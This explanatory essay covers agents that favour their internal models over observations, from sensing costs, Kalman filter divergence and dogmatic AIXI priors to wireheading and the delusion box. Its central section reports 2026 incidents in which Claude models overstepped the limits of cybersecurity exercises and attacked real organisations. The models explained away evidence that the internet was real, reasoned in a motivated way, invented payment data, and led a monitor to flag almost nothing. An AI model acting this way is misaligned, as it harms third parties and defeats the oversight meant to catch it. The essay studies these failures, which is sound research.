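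Suppose the robot tracks its position in a long corridor by counting wheel turns. The wheels slip at random, so the variance of its error grows by q with every step. At each step, the robot loses points equal to the square of the error. It can stop and read a marker on the wall, which gives its exact position but costs c points. If it looks every N steps, its average cost per step is

c/N + q(N − 1)/2

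The first term spreads the cost of one look over N steps. The second is the average squared error, which starts at zero after a look and builds up until the next. The total is smallest at about

N = √(2c/q)

The table shows the best interval when a look costs 2 points.

| Drift variance q | Best interval between looks | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 steps | 0.195 |
| 0.0001 | 200 steps | 0.020 |
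| 0.000001 | 2,000 steps | 0.002 |

Here q measures the changes that the model fails to predict, so a better model has a lower q. When q is a hundred times smaller, the robot needs to look only a tenth as often. It can stop looking entirely only when q is zero, which is unrealistic for a model of the real world because the world is chaotic, some changes are unforeseeable and the model's size is limited.

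This assumes that the robot keeps working indefinitely. If q is 0.01 and the robot starts from a known position, it should not look at all during a job of 28 steps or fewer, because looking would hurt its performance more than the errors it prevents would.

An agent may also have good reason never to look if its uncertainty stops growing. For example, the robot might estimate the kitchen's temperature, which a thermostat pulls back towards 20 degrees. At each step, the difference from 20 shrinks by 10%, and random disturbances add a variance of 0.01. If the robot always guesses 20, its average squared error settles at about 0.05. One exact reading would reduce its total squared error over all later steps by only about 0.28 points, so a reading that carries a 2-point penalty is never worthwhile. The robot can rationally ignore the real temperature for good, provided that the thermostat keeps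 working, but it won't find out if the thermostat breaks.

### Experiments with scarce observations

Researchers have built agents that decide at each step whether to give up some reward for an observation. *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (2025) lists work on an equivalent problem going back to 1994. In the version in *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022), an agent that skips the observation still receives its reward but can't see how large it was.

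In *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021) tested such agents on a simulated patient with sepsis. At each of five steps, the agent chose whether to use antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a ventilator. It also chose whether to give up points to measure heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, the agent earned 1 point if the patient went home, 0 if the patient died and 0.25 otherwise.

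When ordering the tests deducted 0.1 points, an agent that chose when to order them scored 0.754 on average, compared with 0.492 for one that always ordered them. With a deduction of 0.05, the scores were 0.740 and 0.638. Keeping the patient alive in hospital for all five steps would have scored 0.693, more than the agent that always ordered tests scored with either deduction. The selective agent could skip tests because it had already learned its model by ordering them at every step of 1,000 practice episodes.

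In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) calculate the value of each look before the agent takes it. In their simplest example, the best action without looking succeeds 80% of the time and the best action after looking always succeeds, so a look is worth up to 0.2 points. They tried the method on a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid in which the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal without falling into a hole and lost 0.05 points for each look.

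When every move worked as intended, the agent learned to reach the goal every time without looking. In another version, each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one. There it looked an average of 2.65 times per episode and scored 0.75, while two earlier methods that ended up never looking scored about 0.4. On an even more slippery lake, every method failed almost completely. In a separate test with different penalties for looking, all the methods stopped looking at some penalty levels where it would still have been worthwhile to look.

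Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) developed one of the methods that never looked. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, they reported that their agent naturally shifted from penalized measurements to its own estimates, and that this increased its reward. Krale and colleagues found that the learning rule makes this shift inevitable. The rule keeps one score for taking an action with a look and another for taking it without one. It updates both with the same reward and next state, but subtracts a penalty for looking from the first. The first score therefore always ends up lower, however useful the information is. So an agent's growing reliance on its model is not by itself evidence that the model has become good enough.

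In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) studied an agent that could not choose when to look. Their method, observational dropout, let the agent see each real observation only with a fixed probability. The rest of the time, the policy received the output of an internal model, with no signal to show which observations were real. The researchers adjusted the model and the policy together, keeping changes that earned more reward in the real task, and never trained the model to predict.

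The task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. The agent still succeeded when it saw only 10% of the real frames, and about half the time when it saw 5%. Each real frame reset the model to the true state, so errors could build up only until the next one. Freeman and colleagues think the model learned mainly the difficult swing, because an occasional real frame was enough to keep the pole balanced.

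The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside these models. The best policies could swing up the real pole but balanced it only briefly. In one model, the pole came to rest at a slight angle, which a real pole would not do. Models from agents that had seen many real frames were less useful for training, since those agents had hardly needed a model. Agents that had seen few real frames developed better models, but they still relied on those frames to keep the pole up.

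### When a model is overconfident

A robot has to use its own estimate of q to decide how often to look. Suppose the robot in the corridor believes that q is 0.0001 when it is really 0.01. It will look every 200 steps and lose about 1 point per step, when the best schedule would lose about 0.2. If it instead believes that q is 0.01 when it is really 0.0001, it will lose only about 0.1 points per step, when the best schedule would lose 0.02. Overconfidence also affects what an agent learns from each observation, even when there is no penalty for looking.

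The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, makes this effect easy to calculate. It stores an estimate and a variance P, which represents how uncertain the estimate is. At each step, it first predicts the next value and adds the assumed drift variance q to P. It then compares the prediction with a new measurement, whose noise has variance R, and corrects the estimate:

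new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

K is called the gain. When P is large, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves most of the way to the measurement. When P is small, the estimate hardly moves. After the correction, the filter multiplies P by 1 − K, so each measurement reduces the uncertainty in the estimate.

Suppose the robot uses this method to estimate its charging dock's position along a wall, in centimetres. The starting variance and R are both 1, and the designers assume that docks don't move, so they set q to 0. The gain is 1/2 for the first measurement, 1/3 for the second and 1/(n + 1) for the nth. If somebody moves the dock 10 cm after 100 measurements, the gain for the next measurement is 1/102, so the estimate moves by only about 0.1 cm.

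The next table compares this filter with one that assumes a small drift. It ignores random noise in the measurements after the move.

| Assumed drift variance | First correction after the move | Measurements needed to get within 1 cm | Typical error if the dock never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 cm | 909 | 0.10 cm after 100 measurements, and falling |
| 0.01 | 0.95 cm | 24 | 0.22 cm |

Given the same data, the filter with no assumed drift is more accurate than the other filter as long as the dock stays put. Once the dock moves, it needs almost 40 times as many measurements as the other filter to catch up.

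Engineers call this failure filter divergence. *Numerical Instabilities in Kalman Filters* (2022) describes it as the estimated variance falling while the true squared error grows. If the dock crept steadily along the wall, the estimate from the filter with no assumed drift would stay near the average of the dock's past positions and fall further behind with every step, while P kept shrinking. According to the documentation for pytcl, a software library, a filter with too little assumed drift gives its model too much weight and lags behind a manoeuvring target.

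Designers can also accidentally make a filter overconfident. According to *A new framework for nonlinear Kalman filters* (2024), the usual method often underestimates its uncertainty when measurements aren't a linear function of the state. Rounding errors can even give the gain the wrong sign.

Engineers detect divergence by checking whether the differences between measurements and predictions have the variance the filter calculates for them, P + R. For the dock, this is about 1.01, so a difference of 10 cm is ten standard deviations, and a run of such differences is nearly impossible if the model is right. In their lecture slides *Kalman Filter Properties*, Gustafsson and Hendeby recommend redesigning the filter if its model of the world or the sensor is wrong, and restarting it if the cause is bad sensor data or a numerical problem.

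The same check can make matters worse. Many filters treat a very surprising measurement as a sensor fault and discard it. If the filter with no assumed drift discards anything more than three standard deviations from its prediction, it will discard almost every measurement after the dock moves, and P will never rise. The estimate could stay 10 cm off indefinitely, even though the sensor is measuring the correct position. With an assumed drift of 0.01, P grows with every discarded measurement, and the filter starts accepting measurements of the new position after at most about 1,000 steps. A designer could speed this up by treating a single surprising measurement as a fault but a long run of similar ones as a change in the world.

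### Beliefs that prevent their own test

An agent that assumes zero drift gives some possibilities a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. A tiny probability is much less of a problem, as long as evidence keeps coming in. Each dirty reading from the robot's sensor multiplies the odds of dirt by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the readings are independent, ten in a row raise a probability of one in a million to about 77%.

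That calculation assumes the robot has no other explanation for the readings. Suppose it also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sensor fault that would produce exactly the same readings in a clean kitchen. The fault then remains 1,000 times as likely as dirt, no matter how many readings arrive. The robot would need a different kind of evidence, such as a camera image, to tell the two apart.

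A rational agent may also avoid the evidence it needs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI gives each environment some initial probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is a useful test case because it has unlimited computing power and doesn't rule out the true environment at the start.

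Leike and Hutter constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of initial probabilities that keeps AIXI following almost any policy they choose. They add an environment that looks perfectly normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If ξ is the original mixture of environments and ν is the punishing one, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees changes their relative probabilities. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Deviating can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because the agent expects a reward only if ν is false. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than ε.

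For example, the robot might clean only the hallway, earning an average reward of 0.1 per step, and believe there is a 99% chance that leaving would end all reward forever. Even if the other rooms would give a perfect reward of 1 per step in the remaining 1% of cases, the expected reward for leaving is only 0.01 per step, so the robot stays. After a thousand more days in the hallway, it would still give the other rooms a 1% chance of being harmless, because it never enters them to find out.

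This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the robot doesn't regard the test as free. It can find out what happens when it leaves the hallway only by leaving, and it expects to lose nearly everything if it does.

The agent may still predict its own experience well. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of its future reward converges on the truth for the policy it follows. Its errors concern actions it never takes, so an observer who checked only whether the robot's forecasts came true would find nothing wrong with its model of the hallway. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a dogmatic prior makes AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

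The proof uses a deliberately perverse prior, and Leike and Hutter call the construction unnatural. They also point out that nobody has found a natural prior that would rule out such cases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to more classes of environments. The threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in some environments where every state remains reachable, if they look far enough ahead.

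The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates it should. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The robot would pick the harmless hypothesis about 1% of the time, leave the hallway, and discover its mistake.

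But the belief might be true. Leike and Hutter warn that one version of AIXI that explores has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If there is an open stairwell just beyond the hallway, the robot is right to stay where it is, but its observations in the hallway would be the same whether or not the stairwell existed.

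## Do today's AI systems hold to their own picture against the evidence?

Leike and Hutter's agent keeps its false belief because it never encounters the evidence against it. An agent can also see such evidence and explain it away, as several AI systems did for hours at a time in 2026. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

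These systems were language-model agents. Such an agent writes out its reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, reads the output as its observation, and reasons again. It has no separate belief state that researchers can read directly, so they have to infer what it believes from its written reasoning, its answers to questions, its actions and the activity inside its network. These sources don't always agree.

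### Taking the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which models took harmful actions against real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise required a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target, but the models went beyond those targets. Three of the incidents were single runs and the other consisted of four runs. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

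The models had good reason to expect a simulation at first, because the practice targets were simulated and such exercises often include realistic details. Their mistake was to assume that everything else they could reach was simulated too.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to solve its exercise by publishing harmful software, which would hurt nobody if the internet was simulated. Early in the run, it wrote that one web page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it noted that the plan would then be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its grounds were that it didn't recognise the organisations that had certified the websites' connections, although they were genuine, and that the systems gave the year as 2026.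 When real companies' security scanners later ran the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

An internal research model with similar capabilities investigated much more thoroughly whether the internet it had reached was real. Its practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and it reached the internet while searching for the target. It used about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, on the question. The websites' certificates were genuine, but a well-known public data store seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

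Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of its exercise, after trying eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible.

### The same evidence without the story

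Anthropic tested whether the models could recognise the evidence by showing each output from the Mythos 5 run to a fresh instance of the same model, without the preceding context. The researchers did the same with the evidence the internal model had gathered while deliberating. The table compares the fresh instances' judgements with what the original models wrote.

| Judgement of the evidence | Mythos 5, whole run | Internal model, while deliberating |
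|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances: real | 79% | 66% |
| Original run: real | 1% | 31% |
| Original run: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original run: ambiguous or no view | 27% | 31% |

The fresh instances' answers show that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the context of the run biased how the original model read those signs. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the fresh instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model commented only when the subject came up. The fresh instances also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access. A rational agent that trusted this instruction would need more evidence than they did to conclude that the system was real.

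But its doubts should still have added up, as the cleaning robot's did when ten dirty readings in a row overcame a starting probability of one in a million. If an agent explains away each output and then returns to its starting estimate, its doubts never add up, so it can stay confident through hundreds of outputs.

The agent could instead suppose that the simulation produces exactly the same outputs as the real internet. It then couldn't use those outputs to tell the two apart, as with the sensor fault that looked exactly like dirt. But building such a simulation for one exercise would take enormous effort, and each new realistic detail should have made the idea less plausible. Mythos 5 treated such details as signs of an elaborate simulation.

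Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged it in about 88% of its answers. By the 250th of its 1,881 actions, the figure was about 15%, and for a long stretch in the middle it was close to zero.

Some of the largest changes came when the system compacted the context, shortening the record of earlier work to make room for more. After the first compaction, acknowledgement fell almost to zero. After the second, it rose to about 40% before settling at around 30%. Compaction changes the agent's notes but not the outside world, so the agent's stated belief depended partly on its own account of events.

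The internal model also usually repeated its mistake when Anthropic replayed its deliberation, concluding in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated. In other replays, the researchers supplied only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, and the model read it correctly and left the real systems alone every time. But it kept pursuing the task, and always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

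### Changing the evidence and watching the actions

Anthropic also ran something close to the test of correction, in which an experimenter changes the world and sees whether the agent's behaviour eventually changes. The researchers edited what Mythos 5 had just observed and let it continue from there, repeating this many times with different edits.

When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote in about 11% of the unedited continuations that the target might be real. Adding signs of a real system raised this to 88%, while adding signs of a simulation lowered it almost to zero. But the model took actions outside its practice environment about 45% of the time in all three conditions, so the cues had no clear effect on what it did.

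A single explicit line had a much larger effect. When an edited output stated that the system was live on the public internet and not a copy, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of these continuations it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. It could therefore still respond to the outside world, but only when the evidence left almost no room for interpretation.

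Reminders about the limits of the task wore off quickly. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to deal only with systems named in its instructions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when it had taken one more turn, and 40% of the time after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal model and Opus 4.7.

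Which cue stops a model depends on the belief behind its action. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real but was wrong about having permission, so a record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference. It acted against the target in 69% of unedited continuations and 67% of those with the record. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only involved reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

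The internal model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic had treated this as cautiously encouraging, since the newest of the three models it had then studied was the only one to stop. The later replays made it look more like luck, because the model stopped within ten actions of the same point only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. It always stopped if they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never if they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

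The internal model's actions depended heavily on the conclusion in its written reasoning, but it seldom drew the right conclusion from the evidence. For Mythos 5, the link between written reasoning and action was also weaker.

### False belief, motivated reasoning or indifference

Anthropic wrote in its July report that most of the models had acted under a false belief about whether their surroundings were real. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour fits what their developers intend. In September, the company withdrew the claim about belief. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements, and that their reasoning had favoured the idea that they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it.

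A false belief still explains part of what happened. The internal model reliably stopped when it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and Mythos 5 abandoned its original route after an explicit statement. It is harder to explain why Mythos 5 carried on at the same rate when it wrote that the target might be real.

Mythos 5 may have accepted too much risk. Suppose that completing an exercise earns 1 point and harming a real company loses 100. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the company is real is below about 1%. At one pause, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. It didn't run systematic tests to find out, though an agent that cared about the harm would have had a strong reason to check.

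The same exchange also suggests motivated reasoning, in which an agent weighs evidence to reach the conclusion it needs. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite a 5% chance, Mythos 5 called its first answer a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, though it had received no new evidence. It also argued that its next step was not the harmful one. After admitting some chance of real harm in similar exchanges, it insisted 56% of the time that there was none, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

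The internal model behaved very differently when new instructions let it end a broken task without a penalty. It then always ended the task within four turns of its target disappearing. This fits the idea that pressure to finish had shaped how it interpreted the evidence.

But "motivated" may be a stronger word than the experiments support. Language models continue the text they are given, and as the run went on, that text included more and more passages where the model had called the internet simulated. Some of the apparent motive could be a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. The fading reminders could have the same cause, since each turn put more of the model's own work between the instruction and the next decision.

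The third reading is that Mythos 5 did not much care whether the system was real or simulated. In five places, it responded to signs that the system was real by noting that its next step would work either way. But none of these steps was itself harmful, and complete indifference wouldn't explain why an explicit statement stopped the original plan.

The readings are compatible. Mythos 5 could have started from a reasonable belief, kept it partly because the task required it, and needed near certainty of harm before it would stop. This combination fits the experiments better than any single reading, though the experiments can't show how much each part contributed.

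### How much the tests can establish

Inferring a belief from written reasoning is risky because a model may leave out or misstate what influenced its choice. Follow-up questions have a similar weakness. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under one wording and in 27% when told that its answer would be a private note. When researchers suggested to the internal model that it had been biased, it conceded the point at least partly every time, and in 28% of answers it decided that the internet was real after all. In some of those answers, it may only have been going along with the researchers' suggestion.

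The researchers also used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated during 234 actions. In 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model had written nothing of the kind. The model might have had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool sometimes makes things up. The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, which may just be an accurate summary of what the model was writing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

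The edited transcripts don't depend on self-reports, so they are more informative about what controlled the models' actions. But another Claude model had to invent the outputs in the longer continuations, and the transcripts already contained harmful actions that the model being tested may simply have continued. AI systems also did most of the grading. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

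Mythos 5's written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's AI monitors to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, compared with about half when the reasoning was removed. The monitor was not an independent check, because it relied on Mythos 5's own explanation.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, so an outside review would count for more. The company has agreed to let METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, investigate the incidents under an initial eight-week agreement, with wide access to transcripts and employees. METR has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's internal risk report of August. The Indian Express article *How is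 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's report of 5 November as separate from its investigation of the incidents, the results of which METR does not appear to have published by then.

Another incident, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, may help to distinguish between the readings. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so the configuration error can't explain its behaviour there. Anthropic has said it will assess that case too, but its September analysis doesn't cover it.

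### Why a model might expect a simulation

Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations. A model that has learned mostly from mock websites and practice tasks has reason to expect more of them, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Training in a simulator can teach an agent useful skills, but it may also teach the agent that its surroundings are probably not real.

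Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took a reckless, dishonest or destructive action and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. It was right about the environment, since the websites were mock-ups. These episodes became less common as training went on, and Anthropic did not find a single cause for the later behaviour.

Other training reduced the problem. Anthropic built tasks that had become impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded models only for accepting failure. It then continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach such limits. The model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, scored about 4.1. Training choices are therefore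 at least partly responsible for a model's tendency to explain away evidence.

More recent models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the situation was simulated. They were right, so the experiment can't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports a later experiment in which four recent Claude models raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for two older ones.

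A model that suspects it is in a simulation could still act as if its surroundings might be real. For a harmful action, the expected loss is a reason to do so even when the suspicion is usually correct. If 98 out of 100 such environments are simulations, an agent that attacks whenever it thinks a simulation is likely will also attack the two real ones.

### Stored knowledge and invented data

Mythos 5's objection to the year 2026 is a knowledge conflict, in which what a language model learned during training disagrees with what it observes. Similar reasoning appeared elsewhere in Anthropic's tests. One model argued that it was really 2025, so certificates dated 2026 pointed to a staged environment. The internal research model raised the possibility that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet set to a future date.

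People may use a language model for months or years after its training data ends, so it should expect the date to be later than anything in that data. A model that assumes the present is the last year its data covers well is like the delivery robot with an out-of-date map. Mythos 5 went further and treated the mismatch as proof that the new information was fake, as if the robot had reached a newly closed street and decided that the barrier was fake.

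The internal model made a similar error when it failed to recognise the genuine certificate organisations. Their absence from its memory was at best weak evidence against them, because no model's memory covers every organisation. But ignoring stored knowledge would also be a bad general rule, since a new document can be wrong or deliberately misleading. The model used its memory well when it compared one certificate with the genuine version stored there and found an exact match, but it then gave that match too little weight.

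Models also sometimes invented the data they needed in some of the faulty training tasks, where the intended solution was unavailable. Mythos 5, for example, lacked the verification number for a payment card and entered a made-up one, on the grounds that the environment was simulated. In its reasoning, the model treated the number as invented. Inventing data is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a false picture of the world. The agent would also have to go on treating the invented data as something it had observed.

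### When agents override an exact simulator

In the Claude incidents, the evidence came from the real world. Agents can also mishandle evidence from a good world model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) found this with nine models that process both images and text. At each step, an agent could act in the environment or try an action in a simulator first.

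The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a puzzle that a badly placed box can make unsolvable. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment in its current state, so any loss of performance had to come from how agents used it. The table shows average success rates across the tasks and how often each agent used the simulator at least once.

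| Agent | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

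Six of the nine agents did worse when they had access to a simulator that gave perfect predictions. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, and its performance fell the most. Requiring agents to use the simulator before acting reduced performance further. The simulator helped in some cases. For example, GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%.

Qian and colleagues describe some agents that kept replanning without making progress, and others that discounted the simulator's predictions and became more confident in a mistaken first idea. In a second group of tasks, which involved questions about images, agents often used a video generator to confirm a single guess. The generator could produce a plausible scene that agreed with the guess even if it was wrong. The researchers suggest that an agent should simulate several competing ideas and see which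 one best matches what it has observed.

The agents that ran the most simulations tended to fail more often, but this may partly be because hard tasks led them to simulate more. GPT-4o helped classify the reasons for success and failure, so those categories are less certain than the success rates. Brief training on 531 successful attempts made one small agent use the simulator more and raised its success rate on the frozen lake from 45% to 48%, but it helped little on unfamiliar tasks. The study covers no models newer than GPT-5, and later systems may use simulators better.

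### A crude picture can be hard to correct

The belief that prevailed in the Mythos 5 run was a single false assumption, that everything it could reach was simulated, rather than a detailed world model. The assumption lasted partly because it predicted so little. Mythos 5 could attribute a convincing website to an elaborate simulation, and the internal model could take an implausibly fast reply as a sign of one.

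A detailed model is easier to refute because it makes more specific predictions. If the cleaning robot's model predicts a clean kitchen floor at noon, one look can show that the prediction was wrong. But a robot that believes only that someone has staged the whole flat can explain almost any floor it sees. Greater accuracy alone would not make a robot more likely to override the evidence with its model.

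When an agent's world model is nearly always right, an agent that discounts surprising observations will usually be right too, so nobody may notice the fault until the world changes. The Kalman filter that ignores its measurements has the same problem. The Claude incidents exposed the fault because the models' picture was wrong from the moment they reached the internet.

None of these systems lost contact with the environment altogether. The Claude models kept reading real outputs, and the right statement at the right moment could change what they did. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the incidents don't involve agents that prefer false inputs.

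The simulator study shows more directly that an agent may not act on a world model even when the model is perfect for its task. The agents had access to exact predictions, and some still acted on their own worse guesses. An agent can therefore come to rely on a poor model if it does not check it properly.

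## Could an agent come to value its model over the world?

An agent that explains away the evidence of a dirty floor ends up with a false belief. Another agent might know that the floor is dirty and still prefer a reading or record that falsely shows it as clean. Researchers have studied this preference mostly in theory, by working out what an ideal planner with a given goal would do.

### The delusion box

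Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. They divided the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and the delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The inner environment returns an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

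o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent can replace d with a program that ignores the world and always outputs, for example, an image of a spotless kitchen.

Ring and Orseau compared four variants of AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. The variants differ in what they try to maximise, and all can discover the box by exploring.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it gives a probability p to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because the agent could earn at most 1 per step if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

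p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists. If r̄ is 0.9, it has to be 91% sure, and exploration can make it that confident.

The goal-seeking agent earns a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. Suppose the real work would take ten steps, while the box could display the right observation in one. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent should use the box if the probability that this will work exceeds 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%.

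The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The inner environment is complicated and causes errors, so the agent programs the box to produce something easy to predict, such as the same blank image at every step.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for observations it can't predict. It can't learn anything about the inner environment from the box's output, because it wrote that output itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the best version of this agent won't keep using the box, and suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind for artificial general intelligence. But a robot with this goal would clean a floor only if it expected to learn something from it.

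Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as arguments rather than proofs. Researchers often call the reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat.

In a delusion box, the reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

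This difference matters if something in the world can damage the agent. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent already receives the maximum reward from the box, so it can lose reward only if something alters its code. It then does best by behaving the same way as an agent designed only to survive. Such an agent would have good reason to watch the world closely and model it accurately, even though it would care about nothing there except threats to itself. Watching for danger would conflict with the prediction-seeking agent's goal, because it would have to accept some prediction errors.

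### The dark room

Critics of some theories of the brain have described behaviour like the prediction-seeking agent's. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others propose that minds work to minimise surprise, meaning observations that are improbable under their models. The critics object that a creature with such a mind should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would ever surprise the creature.

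Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that animals expect to be fed, warm and active. On this view, an animal growing hungry in a dark room finds its hunger surprising, so it leaves to look for food. Ring and Orseau's agent has no such fixed expectations. It earns a point for any correct prediction, including a prediction that its battery will run down.

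The reply explains why an animal would leave a dark room, but it works less well against a delusion box. If the animal could give itself false signals of fullness and warmth, it might sense nothing surprising while it starved. The reply gives expectations the role that goals have in other theories, so whether the animal would use the box depends on whether its expectations are about its body or only about the signals it receives from it.

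### Three goals for the cleaning robot

Suppose the cleaning robot starts the day in a flat with ten dirty rooms and has three possible plans. It can spend the day cleaning and finish five rooms. It can attach a delusion box to its dust sensor, so that the sensor reports ten clean rooms. Or it can leave the sensor alone and edit the map in its world model to mark all ten rooms as clean.

| Plan | Rooms actually clean | Clean rooms according to the sensor | Clean rooms on the map |
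|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Use the delusion box | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Edit the model | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The map still shows no clean rooms after the robot uses the box, because the robot knows it tampered with the sensor and so ignores the readings.

The robot's best plan depends on what its utility function counts. If the function counts rooms the sensor reports as clean, the robot will use the box. If it counts rooms marked clean on the map, the robot will edit the model. If it counts rooms the robot infers will really be clean, the robot will clean, because it can predict that the other two plans wouldn't remove any dirt.

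Counting the rooms it infers are clean protects the robot from the box only if its model includes the sensor. If the model treated every reading as accurate, it would predict that the box makes ten rooms clean. A better model would account for the box producing a "clean" reading whether or not the room is dirty, so the reading would no longer count as evidence.

### Goals about an inferred world

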